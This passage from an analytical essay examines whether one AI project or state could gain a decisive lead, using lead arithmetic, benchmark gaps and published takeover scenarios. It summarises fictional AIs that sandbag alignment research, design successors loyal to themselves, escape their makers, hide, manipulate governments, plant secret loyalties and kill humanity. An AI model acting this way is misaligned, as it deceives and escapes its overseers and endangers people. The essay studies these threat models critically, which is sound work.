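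He worried that the leading project's AI might take over the world, but he didn't expect a group of people to do so. He also thought that a project with an obedient AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised ones, which is close to MIRI's idea of a pivotal act.

Kokotajlo began by arguing from military history that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. In a dogfight against aircraft thirty years older, he wrote, the newer planes would only have to worry about running out of ammunition. Thirty years of progress would take 3 years if progress were 10 times as fast, and a little under four months if it were 100 times as fast.

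The arithmetic is more solid than the historical examples. One reader objected that the German army of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't supply it. Kokotajlo thought it would conquer western Europe before that happened. The same reader pointed out that the US invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 was a political defeat, even though its opponents' serious weapons mostly came from a war that had ended in 1989.

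A more damaging objection is that the thirty-year figure comes from large countries. A project that spends a billion dollars a year has about 1/100,000 of the world's output, and would need to double about seventeen times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had started with an even smaller share of Mexico's wealth. The Spanish conquests, which readers of *Superintelligence* had already argued over, show that income is a poor measure of the ability to conquer, but they are no basis for estimating how long a lead a small company would need.

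Kokotajlo then had to explain how a project could stay so far ahead. He thought that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with everything else, because they would still depend on people working in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought that a project did not need to sell its technology quickly. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit at the time and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

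In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on. They get huge investments or are nationalised, and they keep using public research while hiding their own. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks, spies and sales reduce this to six months. Kokotajlo wrote that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. This is a slip, since six months at 10 to 100 times that pace equals 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

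### What hoarding adds to a lead

The usual objection to a single winner was that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all published innovations plus its own secret ones. The project that has kept the most innovations secret is therefore ahead, however small its share of the world's research.

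As an illustration, suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leader keeps 12 a year to itself, and the follower keeps 10. After five years, the leader can use 560 innovations (500 + 60) and the follower 550 (500 + 50). The leader has stayed ahead while producing only about a tenth of the total. But its advantage is less than 2%, and the follower, which gains 110 innovations a year, will reach 560 in about 33 days.

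Kokotajlo replied that a project with more innovations should also produce new ones faster. In AI, this would happen if the leader used its secret models to do its research. He expected this feedback to widen the gap very quickly.

A few months later he realised that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. If two identical cars speed up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. The same is true of projects that rely entirely on their own research. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks, and published research has the same effect on projects.

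Suppose that each project's secret research speeds up in proportion to everything the project can use, and always makes up a share s of its progress. If the overall pace rises M-fold, the lead in innovations is multiplied by about M^s, but the lead in time is multiplied by M^(s−1). The table starts with a one-year lead at the pace of the industrial era.

| Share of progress from secret research | Lead once progress is 10 times as fast | Lead once progress is 100 times as fast |
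|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 months | 6 days |
| 50% | 3.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 90% | 9.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 12 months |
| *Lead needed, by Kokotajlo's estimate* | *3 years* | *3.6 months* |

At 10 times the old pace, a one-year lead is never enough. At 100 times, it is enough only if about three quarters of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. A project that got only 10% of its progress that way, the figure Kokotajlo had used as an example, would end up with almost no lead.

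He concluded that the argument in his post had failed, and that a decisive strategic advantage becomes less likely the more widely a takeoff is spread among projects. But he still thought one might be possible if a single company did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the calculation above, a fixed share of 30% would be far too small. The share would have to rise, for instance because the company's secret AI sped up its own research far more than public AI sped up everyone else's. Hanson had asked in 2014 why one project should gain so much more from such feedback than the rest of the world, and Kokotajlo's model does not explain this.

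### Coalitions, customers and states

Followers can also pool their secrets. If a third project in the invented example keeps 10 innovations a year secret but shares them with the second, and none of their work overlaps, the two can use 600 innovations after five years, 40 more than the leader.

Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form. In his view, AI progress depends on a few gifted people who talk face to face, which a large group can't easily imitate. A large group also leaks more, so the leader would learn the coalition's secrets more easily than the coalition would learn the leader's. The second to tenth most powerful countries could usually have defeated the most powerful one together, but they have seldom tried. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength.

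He added that a successful coalition would itself be one project with a decisive strategic advantage. Counting coalitions this way makes the second assumption easier to satisfy but less alarming. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is similarly broad, covering an alliance of leading powers as well as a tyrant. Kokotajlo replied that only a few people would control even a broad coalition's AI. That is a good reason to worry about how a coalition is governed, but it has little to do with the size of anyone's lead.

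In the comments on the post, Christiano asked why a coalition should be so unusual. He expected it to look much like the world economy, where companies already share technology by selling it and use the money to fund their next inventions. A project that refused to sell would soon have less technology than its ordinary competitors and less money for computers. This extends his 2014 argument that a small team would need an enormous rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

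Christiano also responded to the idea that the leader could simply buy more computing power than anyone else. He replied that if computing was what mattered, much of the world's spending would already be going to it, so owning more than all the others combined would take a coalition of states. He readily agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up.

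Kokotajlo partly agreed. In a booming economy, investors who could afford to fund the leader one year might be relatively poor three years later, unless the project had been selling something. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy and putting the money into a secret project. So the two disagreed much more about companies than about states.

Another reader suggested that a company might be able to sell its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies now do much the same. Customers send requests to a model on the company's computers and never receive the model itself. A leader can therefore earn money while keeping most of its methods secret, which weakens Christiano's objection. The objection still has some force because competitors can study the model's answers, train their own models on them, and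 use the product in their own research.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The first of the seven assumptions, self-acceleration, was pure speculation in 2008. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, now tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks. In March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months.

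Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in twenty months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but this comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

Self-acceleration would produce a shorter doubling time, but so would larger budgets for chips and staff, and the trend alone can't separate the causes. A model that can do tasks 27 times as long doesn't make research 27 times as fast, because it still fails half the time at that length, and research includes slow experiments and decisions whose results nobody can check for months. But METR's figures do make it hard to argue that AI is too weak at technical work to contribute much to its own development.

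In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI ability. This makes self-acceleration more plausible, because an AI can look for better algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test new algorithms by training models with them, and AI researchers need the same chips for this as human researchers do.

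None of this shows whether the feedback favours the leader. If every developer's AI speeds up its research by the same factor, the whole field moves faster and the time gaps between projects stay the same, as with the two cars.

### How large are the leads?

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which companies run on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, compares them on an index that combines dozens of tests. Its *Open-weight models* also compares their cyber capabilities separately. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

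| What the tests compare | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, measured in October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

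The difference between the last two rows suggests that the general figures are too low. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes without meaning to, and this seems to help open models more. Cyber capabilities also matter more for seizing power than most of what the general index measures. How the gap is changing is less clear than its size. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described it as slightly wider than in October 2025, but the change, from three months to four, is small.

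Lags of this kind can also understate how far behind a developer is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Open developers took 3.4 months to match GPT-5.4, but they might need much longer to reach 60, particularly if each further point is harder to gain.

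Four months is close to the lead that Kokotajlo considered sufficient if progress were 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, it would be worth just over thirty years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 times as fast it would be worth only a little over three. AI may be improving at something like the higher rate, but factories, weapons and armies are not, and they still matter in a war. On the general index, the lag in AI is similar to the shorter ones in Bostrom's list of technology races, such as the lag for satellites.

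The leading companies are closer to one another than these figures suggest. One calculation from Epoch's index compares each company's best released model with the overall trend from 2024 onwards. OpenAI ranged from 1.6 months ahead of the trend to 5.7 months behind it, and xAI from 1 month to 11.5 months behind. Google DeepMind went from 7.2 months behind to 0.6 months ahead in May 2024, evidently because it released a new model.

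This is strong evidence against a large lead among released models. Google's jump also shows that such scores are a poor measure of what a company has not yet released, since Google must have had the new model, or most of it, while it still appeared to be seven months behind.

### What a leading project can hide

In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than those they have released. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, many employees doubt that the companies can release their strongest models safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If they did, the companies would become more secretive, much as Kokotajlo imagined, though partly out of caution rather than a wish to win.

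The real gap between these companies and everyone else is therefore larger than the public one. If a company's best internal model were six months ahead of its best public model (an invented figure), then open-weight developers who are about four months behind the public model would be about ten months behind the internal one. Neither the company's customers nor most governments would see the difference.

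But Axios described two companies with such models. If their unreleased models are about equally good, neither company is far ahead of the other, and the second assumption still fails. If one has made a breakthrough that the other lacks, public scores would not show it until the company released a model that used it. Axios also gave no measurement for "far more powerful", so we can't tell from its description how many months of progress the companies are holding back.

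The report is mixed evidence about secrecy. The public learned that the models exist and that some have been hard to control in internal tests, but not how they work. The Omega Team would have regarded that disclosure as a disaster. Kokotajlo's hoarding argument depends only on the methods staying secret, while a covert takeover like the Omegas' also depends on outsiders not knowing that the models exist.

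Data centres are much harder to hide than models. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published in September, Epoch AI estimated that the computers at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, could draw 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can photograph such a site, and its owner needs land, building permits and an electricity supply, all of which leave records. The Omegas build theirs through shell companies without attracting attention, which nobody could do now. The desktop computer Yudkowsky had in mind would be far too weak.

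However, outsiders who can see the data centres can still misjudge how much computing is used to train a model. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

By a rough calculation, one such training run would need only a small part of the largest site. A chip like Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 30,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in about three months and draw around 40 megawatts, less than a twentieth of Colossus 2's capacity. The experiments that lead up to a run need more computing power, as does running thousands of copies of the finished model, so a small group still couldn't do all this unnoticed. But a company that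 already owns large data centres could train a much better model unnoticed among its ordinary work. Satellite images can show a government which companies are able to do this, but the government would need inspectors or informants inside a company to find out whether it had.

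## Later scenarios in which one project or state still wins

Leads of a few months are small by the standards of the early stories, but writers have kept publishing scenarios with a single winner. Four of these, from 2024 and 2025, differ mainly in who wins: a state; a company's AI or the people who oversee it; an AI that escapes from its makers; and a few insiders who seize their own country. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, who had both argued about runaway projects for years, each co-wrote one of the four.

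### A state with a two-year lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence well before China, because he thought whoever got there first could defeat everyone else.

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. He took this as an example of what a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology can do, and argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

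For that to be true, superintelligence has to speed up military technology by a factor of 7 to 30. Aschenbrenner imagined armies going through the whole of the 20th century's progress in under a decade, which is a little more than 10 times the usual speed. At 10 times, a two-year lead amounts to 20 years of progress at the usual speed, which only just passes the Gulf War test, and a one-year lead fails it. He thought a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion was very fast, because the first superintelligences might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new kind of army.

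But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expected better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to sabotage the weapons, and robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Any of these might be possible, but they would have to work almost perfectly the first time, since one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. They would also take time to build, and Aschenbrenner granted in a footnote that the side falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's data centres first.

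Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead. He thought Chinese chips offered only two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's, and that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Western laboratories had better algorithms, perhaps equivalent to having a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times as large, but their security was so poor that spies could steal them. In his view, somebody could explain the essential ideas in an hour-long call.

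Secrecy therefore serves a different purpose here than in the Omega tale. Everyone knows the project exists, and the difficulty is stopping rivals from stealing its methods and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Aschenbrenner demanded secrecy and expected the lead to disappear without it.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead to impose a settlement. Once it was clear that it would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting rules against spreading dangerous AI. An alliance able to enforce such rules everywhere would have much the same veto as the operators in MIRI's 2017 plan. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty between close competitors "fanciful", because if a lead of a few months can be decisive, each side will be tempted to cheat with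 a secret crash programme.

His precedent for the settlement is the United States' offer of help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation. The history fits his plan badly. While the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when five countries had already tested bombs and neither superpower could disarm the other. This is fair evidence that rivals can agree on limits, but it doesn't show that a leader can dictate them.

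Aschenbrenner had less to say about who would control the AI inside the winning country. He warned that a dictator with obedient robot police might never fall, and that anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it. He hoped the constitutional tradition would protect the United States, but Katzke and Futerman thought a successful project might destroy that tradition.

### What does the winner do next?

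Later in 2024, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen supposed that the United States builds AGI a year or two before China. The success proves that AGI is possible, and China starts a crash programme of its own. Branwen then asks people who favour racing an awkward question about what the United States does in the meantime.

In Branwen's account, a government that built AGI before China could hack the Chinese projects as heavily as it dared, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or appease China by sharing the technology. It could also have a year of very fast economic growth before the Chinese AGIs arrived. Branwen wanted advocates of racing to say which of these they had in mind, and why a government would do it when easier stopgaps were available. Branwen also argued that asking the AGIs for ideas wasn't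 a plan if they could only suggest things the government had already ruled out.

Branwen thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project. Building the bomb guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want one. Von Neumann's proposal to attack Moscow immediately might at least have preserved the American monopoly, but nobody was going to carry it out. Branwen thought the United States would have been better off never getting into that position.

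Even if self-acceleration keeps improving the leader's AI during the year, the follower can go through the same improvements a year later, like the second car on Kokotajlo's motorway ramp, unless the leader acts to stop it. So a lead can bring lasting control only if the leader is willing to use it before it runs out, which means that if the fifth assumption fails, the seventh fails too.

Aschenbrenner's answer to Branwen is the imposed settlement. But it depends on China believing that refusal would lead to something worse, and the most obvious possibilities are the attacks that Branwen doubted any government would order.

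### A company that automates its own research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed of the four scenarios. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI in the meantime, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vaguer story would be more likely to come true but would give readers less to disagree with.

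OpenBrain, a fictional American company, focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. Its models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, help it find better algorithms faster. The table's middle column gives the speed of this algorithmic progress relative to human researchers working without AI. AI 2027 calculates the last column from the middle one by assuming that about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate.

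| Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| January 2027 | 3 times | 2 times |
| March 2027 | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| June 2027 | 10 times | 5.5 times |
| August 2027 | 25 times | 13 times |
| September 2027 | 50 times | 25.5 times |

These speed-ups are small relative to the workforce behind them. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because extra programming brings diminishing returns and experiments still need chips. This is a better treatment of self-acceleration than Yudkowsky's bond and nuclear pile analogies, because readers can dispute each number. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing everyone at everything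 within 2027, but AI 2027 says this could plausibly take anywhere from a fifth of that time to five times as long.

China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. By then its AI speeds up its research tenfold, as OpenBrain's did in June. Without AI help, researchers would need between 20 and 50 months to make the algorithmic progress OpenBrain made in those two months. DeepCent still moves half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has 10% of the world's AI computing power to OpenBrain's 20%. The other American companies are further behind, and in July they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January.

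At first, only the team that built Agent-2, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies know what it can do. This is nearly the opposite of the Omega Team's situation, because China, the main rival, knows more about Agent-2 than the American public or America's allies do.

The American government also intervenes. It tightens OpenBrain's security, wiretaps its staff, and draws up plans to seize other companies' data centres and bomb China's. But officials fear losing to China more than they fear OpenBrain, so most of what they do helps the company go faster. Governments here react in time, unlike those in the early stories, but the race determines how they react.

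In September researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment research, as if the noise had disrupted a deliberate attempt to do badly. An employee leaks a memo about the findings to the press, and the government insists on an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Both endings begin with a 6 to 4 committee vote, in one to keep using Agent-4 and in the other to slow down, so two members voting differently would change the outcome.

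### The two endings of AI 2027

In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027", Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 gains influence by giving excellent advice and doing favours. It could perhaps attempt a coup by December 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it waits. According to "AI 2027", the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, since the people it advises already want to believe that it is safe.

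Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories are producing a million robots a month. The two AIs then propose a peace agreement under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people think it serves both countries. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

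No company or country wins this race, and OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent hardly matters at the end, because the leading AIs join forces as Consensus-1. Kokotajlo had counted this kind of coalition as a single project in 2019, and Consensus-1 is a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Taking over takes much longer than becoming superintelligent. Agent-5 reaches superintelligence in December 2027, and building the robots and factories takes another two and a half years.

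In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, catches its copies contradicting one another, and shuts it down. Researchers go back to weaker models that reason in readable English. The delay erases OpenBrain's lead, so the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to close the top five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share.

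By February 2028 OpenBrain's new AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold, and American cyberattacks slow DeepCent, the Chinese project, by 40%. The President chooses to race for outright victory, but the AIs settle the outcome first, when DeepCent's misaligned AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 a bloodless coup with help from drones brings down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

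The committee has grown to between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the President. Its members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot. They allow a mostly fair election in 2028, partly out of principle and partly because they fear that somebody would expose them otherwise. But the authors don't think a committee can hold all the real power for long while democracy continues as usual. Eventually it has to give up that power or use it, and if it uses it, its rule could last indefinitely.

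The committee's shared logs make use of the fear of betrayal that Bostrom thought might restrain a human group. But they are a weak safeguard, because a united majority could purge the other members and change the rules. The scenario describes the good outcome as muddling through by luck, with decent people winning the power struggles, and doesn't recommend it.

### What changed since Kokotajlo's 2019 forecast

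Much of Kokotajlo's 2019 argument reappears in the scenario. The leading company goes quiet, spies reduce its lead, and the government draws it into a national project. The lead over China is shorter, however, falling from six months to two months, whereas in 2019 he imagined a lead falling from a year to six months.

A two-month lead would match the thirty-year lead in Kokotajlo's earlier test only if everything moved 180 times as fast as in the industrial era. OpenBrain's research into algorithms eventually reaches that speed, but weapons and factories don't. AI 2027 still predicts that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage by default, and its summary concludes that the race will end in war, a deal or what it calls effective surrender. But neither of the scenario's endings depends on the two-month lead alone. In one, the AIs make a bargain among themselves, and in the other,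 the American side also has five times as many chips.

Access to chips also explains why AI should speed up the leader's research more than everyone else's, which the 2019 model didn't explain. DeepCent has a stolen copy of OpenBrain's AI but still falls behind, because it has less computing power to run the AI and test its ideas. This makes the second assumption easier to defend for a country that controls the supply of chips, but harder to defend for a clever small team.

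Kokotajlo also changed his mind about takeovers by people. In 2019 he didn't expect them, but six years later, in the more hopeful of the endings he and his co-authors wrote, a human group would probably rule the future.

The result is sensitive to the speed of takeoff, as Bostrom's argument would predict. Suppose, as in the invented example from the section on *Superintelligence*, that ability grows a thousandfold during takeoff. *AI 2027* has nine months between the first superhuman programmer and superintelligence, so a project with a two-month lead would finish about 4.6 times as able as its follower. If takeoff lasted 45 months, which *AI 2027* considers plausible, the ratio would be only about 1.4.

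### An AI that wins on its own

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt. Its middle part is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company named Galvanic. The company runs Sable overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable doesn't reason in a human language, so its operators can't easily follow its reasoning. It begins to plan for aims nobody gave it.

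Sable gets a copy of itself out of the company. It then obtains money and computing power and finds people to act for it, some of whom don't know what they are working for. Later it releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors depend on AI to find treatments and to do the work of those who have died, so they give it still more computing power and robots. Sable eventually becomes far more intelligent and uses up the Earth.

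This is recognisably Bostrom's four-phase takeover, but with the phases in a different order. Bostrom's AI goes through an intelligence explosion before it hides, whereas Sable hides first and puts off building a smarter successor because it can't yet be sure that the successor would share its aims. Agent-4 faces the same alignment problem in *AI 2027* and solves it within a couple of months.

The change makes the story less dependent on a very fast takeoff, which answers people who doubt that AI can redesign itself in a week. But it also gives humans more time. An AI that isn't yet vastly superhuman has to steal, hire and experiment for months without giving itself away, while companies and governments run capable AIs of their own that could look for it. So the story depends more on the AI staying hidden than Bostrom's did.

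Galvanic's lead over other companies matters little once Sable has escaped, and Galvanic itself gains nothing. Sable doesn't have to be years ahead of every other AI if it escapes first and acts before anyone builds a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares offered the plot as one of many possible illustrations, and were far more confident of the ending than of how it would come about. That is consistent, since one can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing the moves, but it means that neither the plot's holes nor its vividness should count for much in judging their view.

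### A coup by insiders

*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought in April 2025, is about how heads of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company might seize power in a single country. It resembles the Omega story, except that the protagonists are hostile and start inside the institutions that the Omegas spent years trying to influence.

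Anyone who seizes a country today needs many helpers. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to turn up for work, so enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. AI that can replace soldiers and officials removes this protection. Davidson and colleagues identified three sources of danger.

- *Open loyalty.* A leader replaces staff with AI systems that follow that leader's orders.
- *Secret loyalty.* Somebody trains AI systems to appear to serve the public or the company while they really serve a small group, and other institutions then adopt them.
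- *Exclusive access.* A few people can use AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

*AI 2027* contains a similar analysis, in which the AI Futures Project describes how an AI's open loyalty could become secret. If an AI's rules tell it to obey the chief executive, the chief executive can order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. The group thought this would probably be legal, so an AI that obeyed both its boss and the law might go along with it. Each generation could then pass on the same loyalty until such systems ran much of the government and the army.

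The plotters need a lead over their own country's army, courts and opposition, which is much easier to get than a lead over the rest of the world. A company three months ahead of its competitors might succeed if the armed forces were already using its AI, and a head of state might succeed with no technological lead at all. Control over one country isn't a singleton, but it could become one if the country was also well ahead in AI. This is why it matters so much that Aschenbrenner's plan concentrates power in the United States.

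As precautions, developers can train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. Governments can require military AI to obey the law instead of a particular person. None of these precautions requires solving the whole alignment problem, though checking for hidden loyalties requires better methods for finding out what a model has learned.

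A coup could also go wrong for the plotters. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it completely, because few humans are left to control it. If the AI has aims of its own, the plotter has removed the main obstacle to them. The participant added drily that if the AI handed power back to its owner after a coup, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

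### The seven assumptions in the four scenarios

| Assumption | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It* | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-acceleration | Kept | Kept, with figures | Changed: comes late in the plot | Kept, as one source of exclusive access |
| One project far ahead | Changed: a state, if it stops theft | Changed: two or three months over China | Changed: the AI has to escape first | Changed: ahead of domestic institutions |
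| Secrecy | Changed: hides methods, not the project | Changed: hidden from the public, not from spies | Kept, by the AI | Kept for hidden loyalties |
| Conversion into power | Kept, by military means | Kept, but takes years | Kept, mainly through biology | Changed: uses existing institutions |
| Willingness to use it | Changed: to impose a settlement | Kept for the AI, open for the committee | Kept | Kept |
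| Weak reaction by others | Dropped | Changed: governments act, but speed up | Kept | Kept |
| Permanence | Kept for a dictator, open for the United States | Kept in the race ending, open in the other | Kept | Changed: lasting rule over one country |

The second assumption is the only one that all four scenarios change, and all but Aschenbrenner's weaken it considerably. He still wanted a lead of years, and he wrote before anyone had measured how small the public leads were. The other three need only a short lead, or a lead over fewer opponents, because the AI is already inside the institutions that would have to resist it.

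### Second thoughts and a plan for delay

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one its authors thought most likely for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030, three years later than in the story. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone, was late 2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it was mid-2028.

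Another revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), followed that August. It estimated that the world was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In the story, the superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. At the slower speeds, that would take about 26 to 33 months, putting the arrival between mid-2027 and early 2028.

The update also includes a simple method for forecasting self-acceleration. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

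The starting point is uncertain, however. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR itself thought too low, while Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of 4 times in a survey. Reaching the same 20-fold target would take 33 months starting from 1.2, but nine months starting from 4 with a doubling time of three and a half months. These figures are for programming only, and *AI 2027* itself shows how little of such a gain may carry over to research as a whole.

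Geopolitical events have matched the scenario less well. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and gives them overriding priority in mid-2026, but it had apparently done neither. Chinese models were about four months behind on Epoch AI's index, compared with six in the scenario, though the authors suspected that the index understated the gap. They also changed their takeoff model to allow for the time needed to retrain an AI with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely and weakened the case for a runaway leader a little further.

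In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a different kind of scenario, a recommendation titled *AI 2040* and subtitled "Plan A". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reported that under the plan's verified slowdown, several companies in several countries would advance slowly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

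The plan reverses almost every choice people make in the takeover story. It bans runaway intelligence explosions, keeps several developers close together, replaces secrecy with disclosure and has governments act early. Society still changes greatly under the plan, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster progress and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo conceded to Axios that the intended audience would probably not listen, but thought it was still worth recommending what would be good.

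Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties applies here too, since a country that cheated might gain a decisive lead within months. *AI 2027* suggests a partial answer, estimating that a hidden site with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the former speed, so a year's progress would take twenty years. That is reassuring as long as research depends on chips and inspectors find the large sites, but less so if algorithms keep improving, because the same hidden site could then train a more capable AI every year.

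## Later work in which no single project pulls clear

Other writers have described futures in which AI changes nearly everything but no single project gains a decisive advantage. In some, no project gets far ahead. In others, the leader's rivals notice and attack it, or its lead proves much less useful in a war than its owners had hoped.

### Many AI systems and no leader

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), published the year after *Takeoff speeds*, describes two ways people could lose control of a world full of AI systems without any one system first getting far ahead.

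One of them depends on the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is much harder to do by trial and error, because nobody can quickly check the result. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to make society far better at persuading Bob than at helping him.

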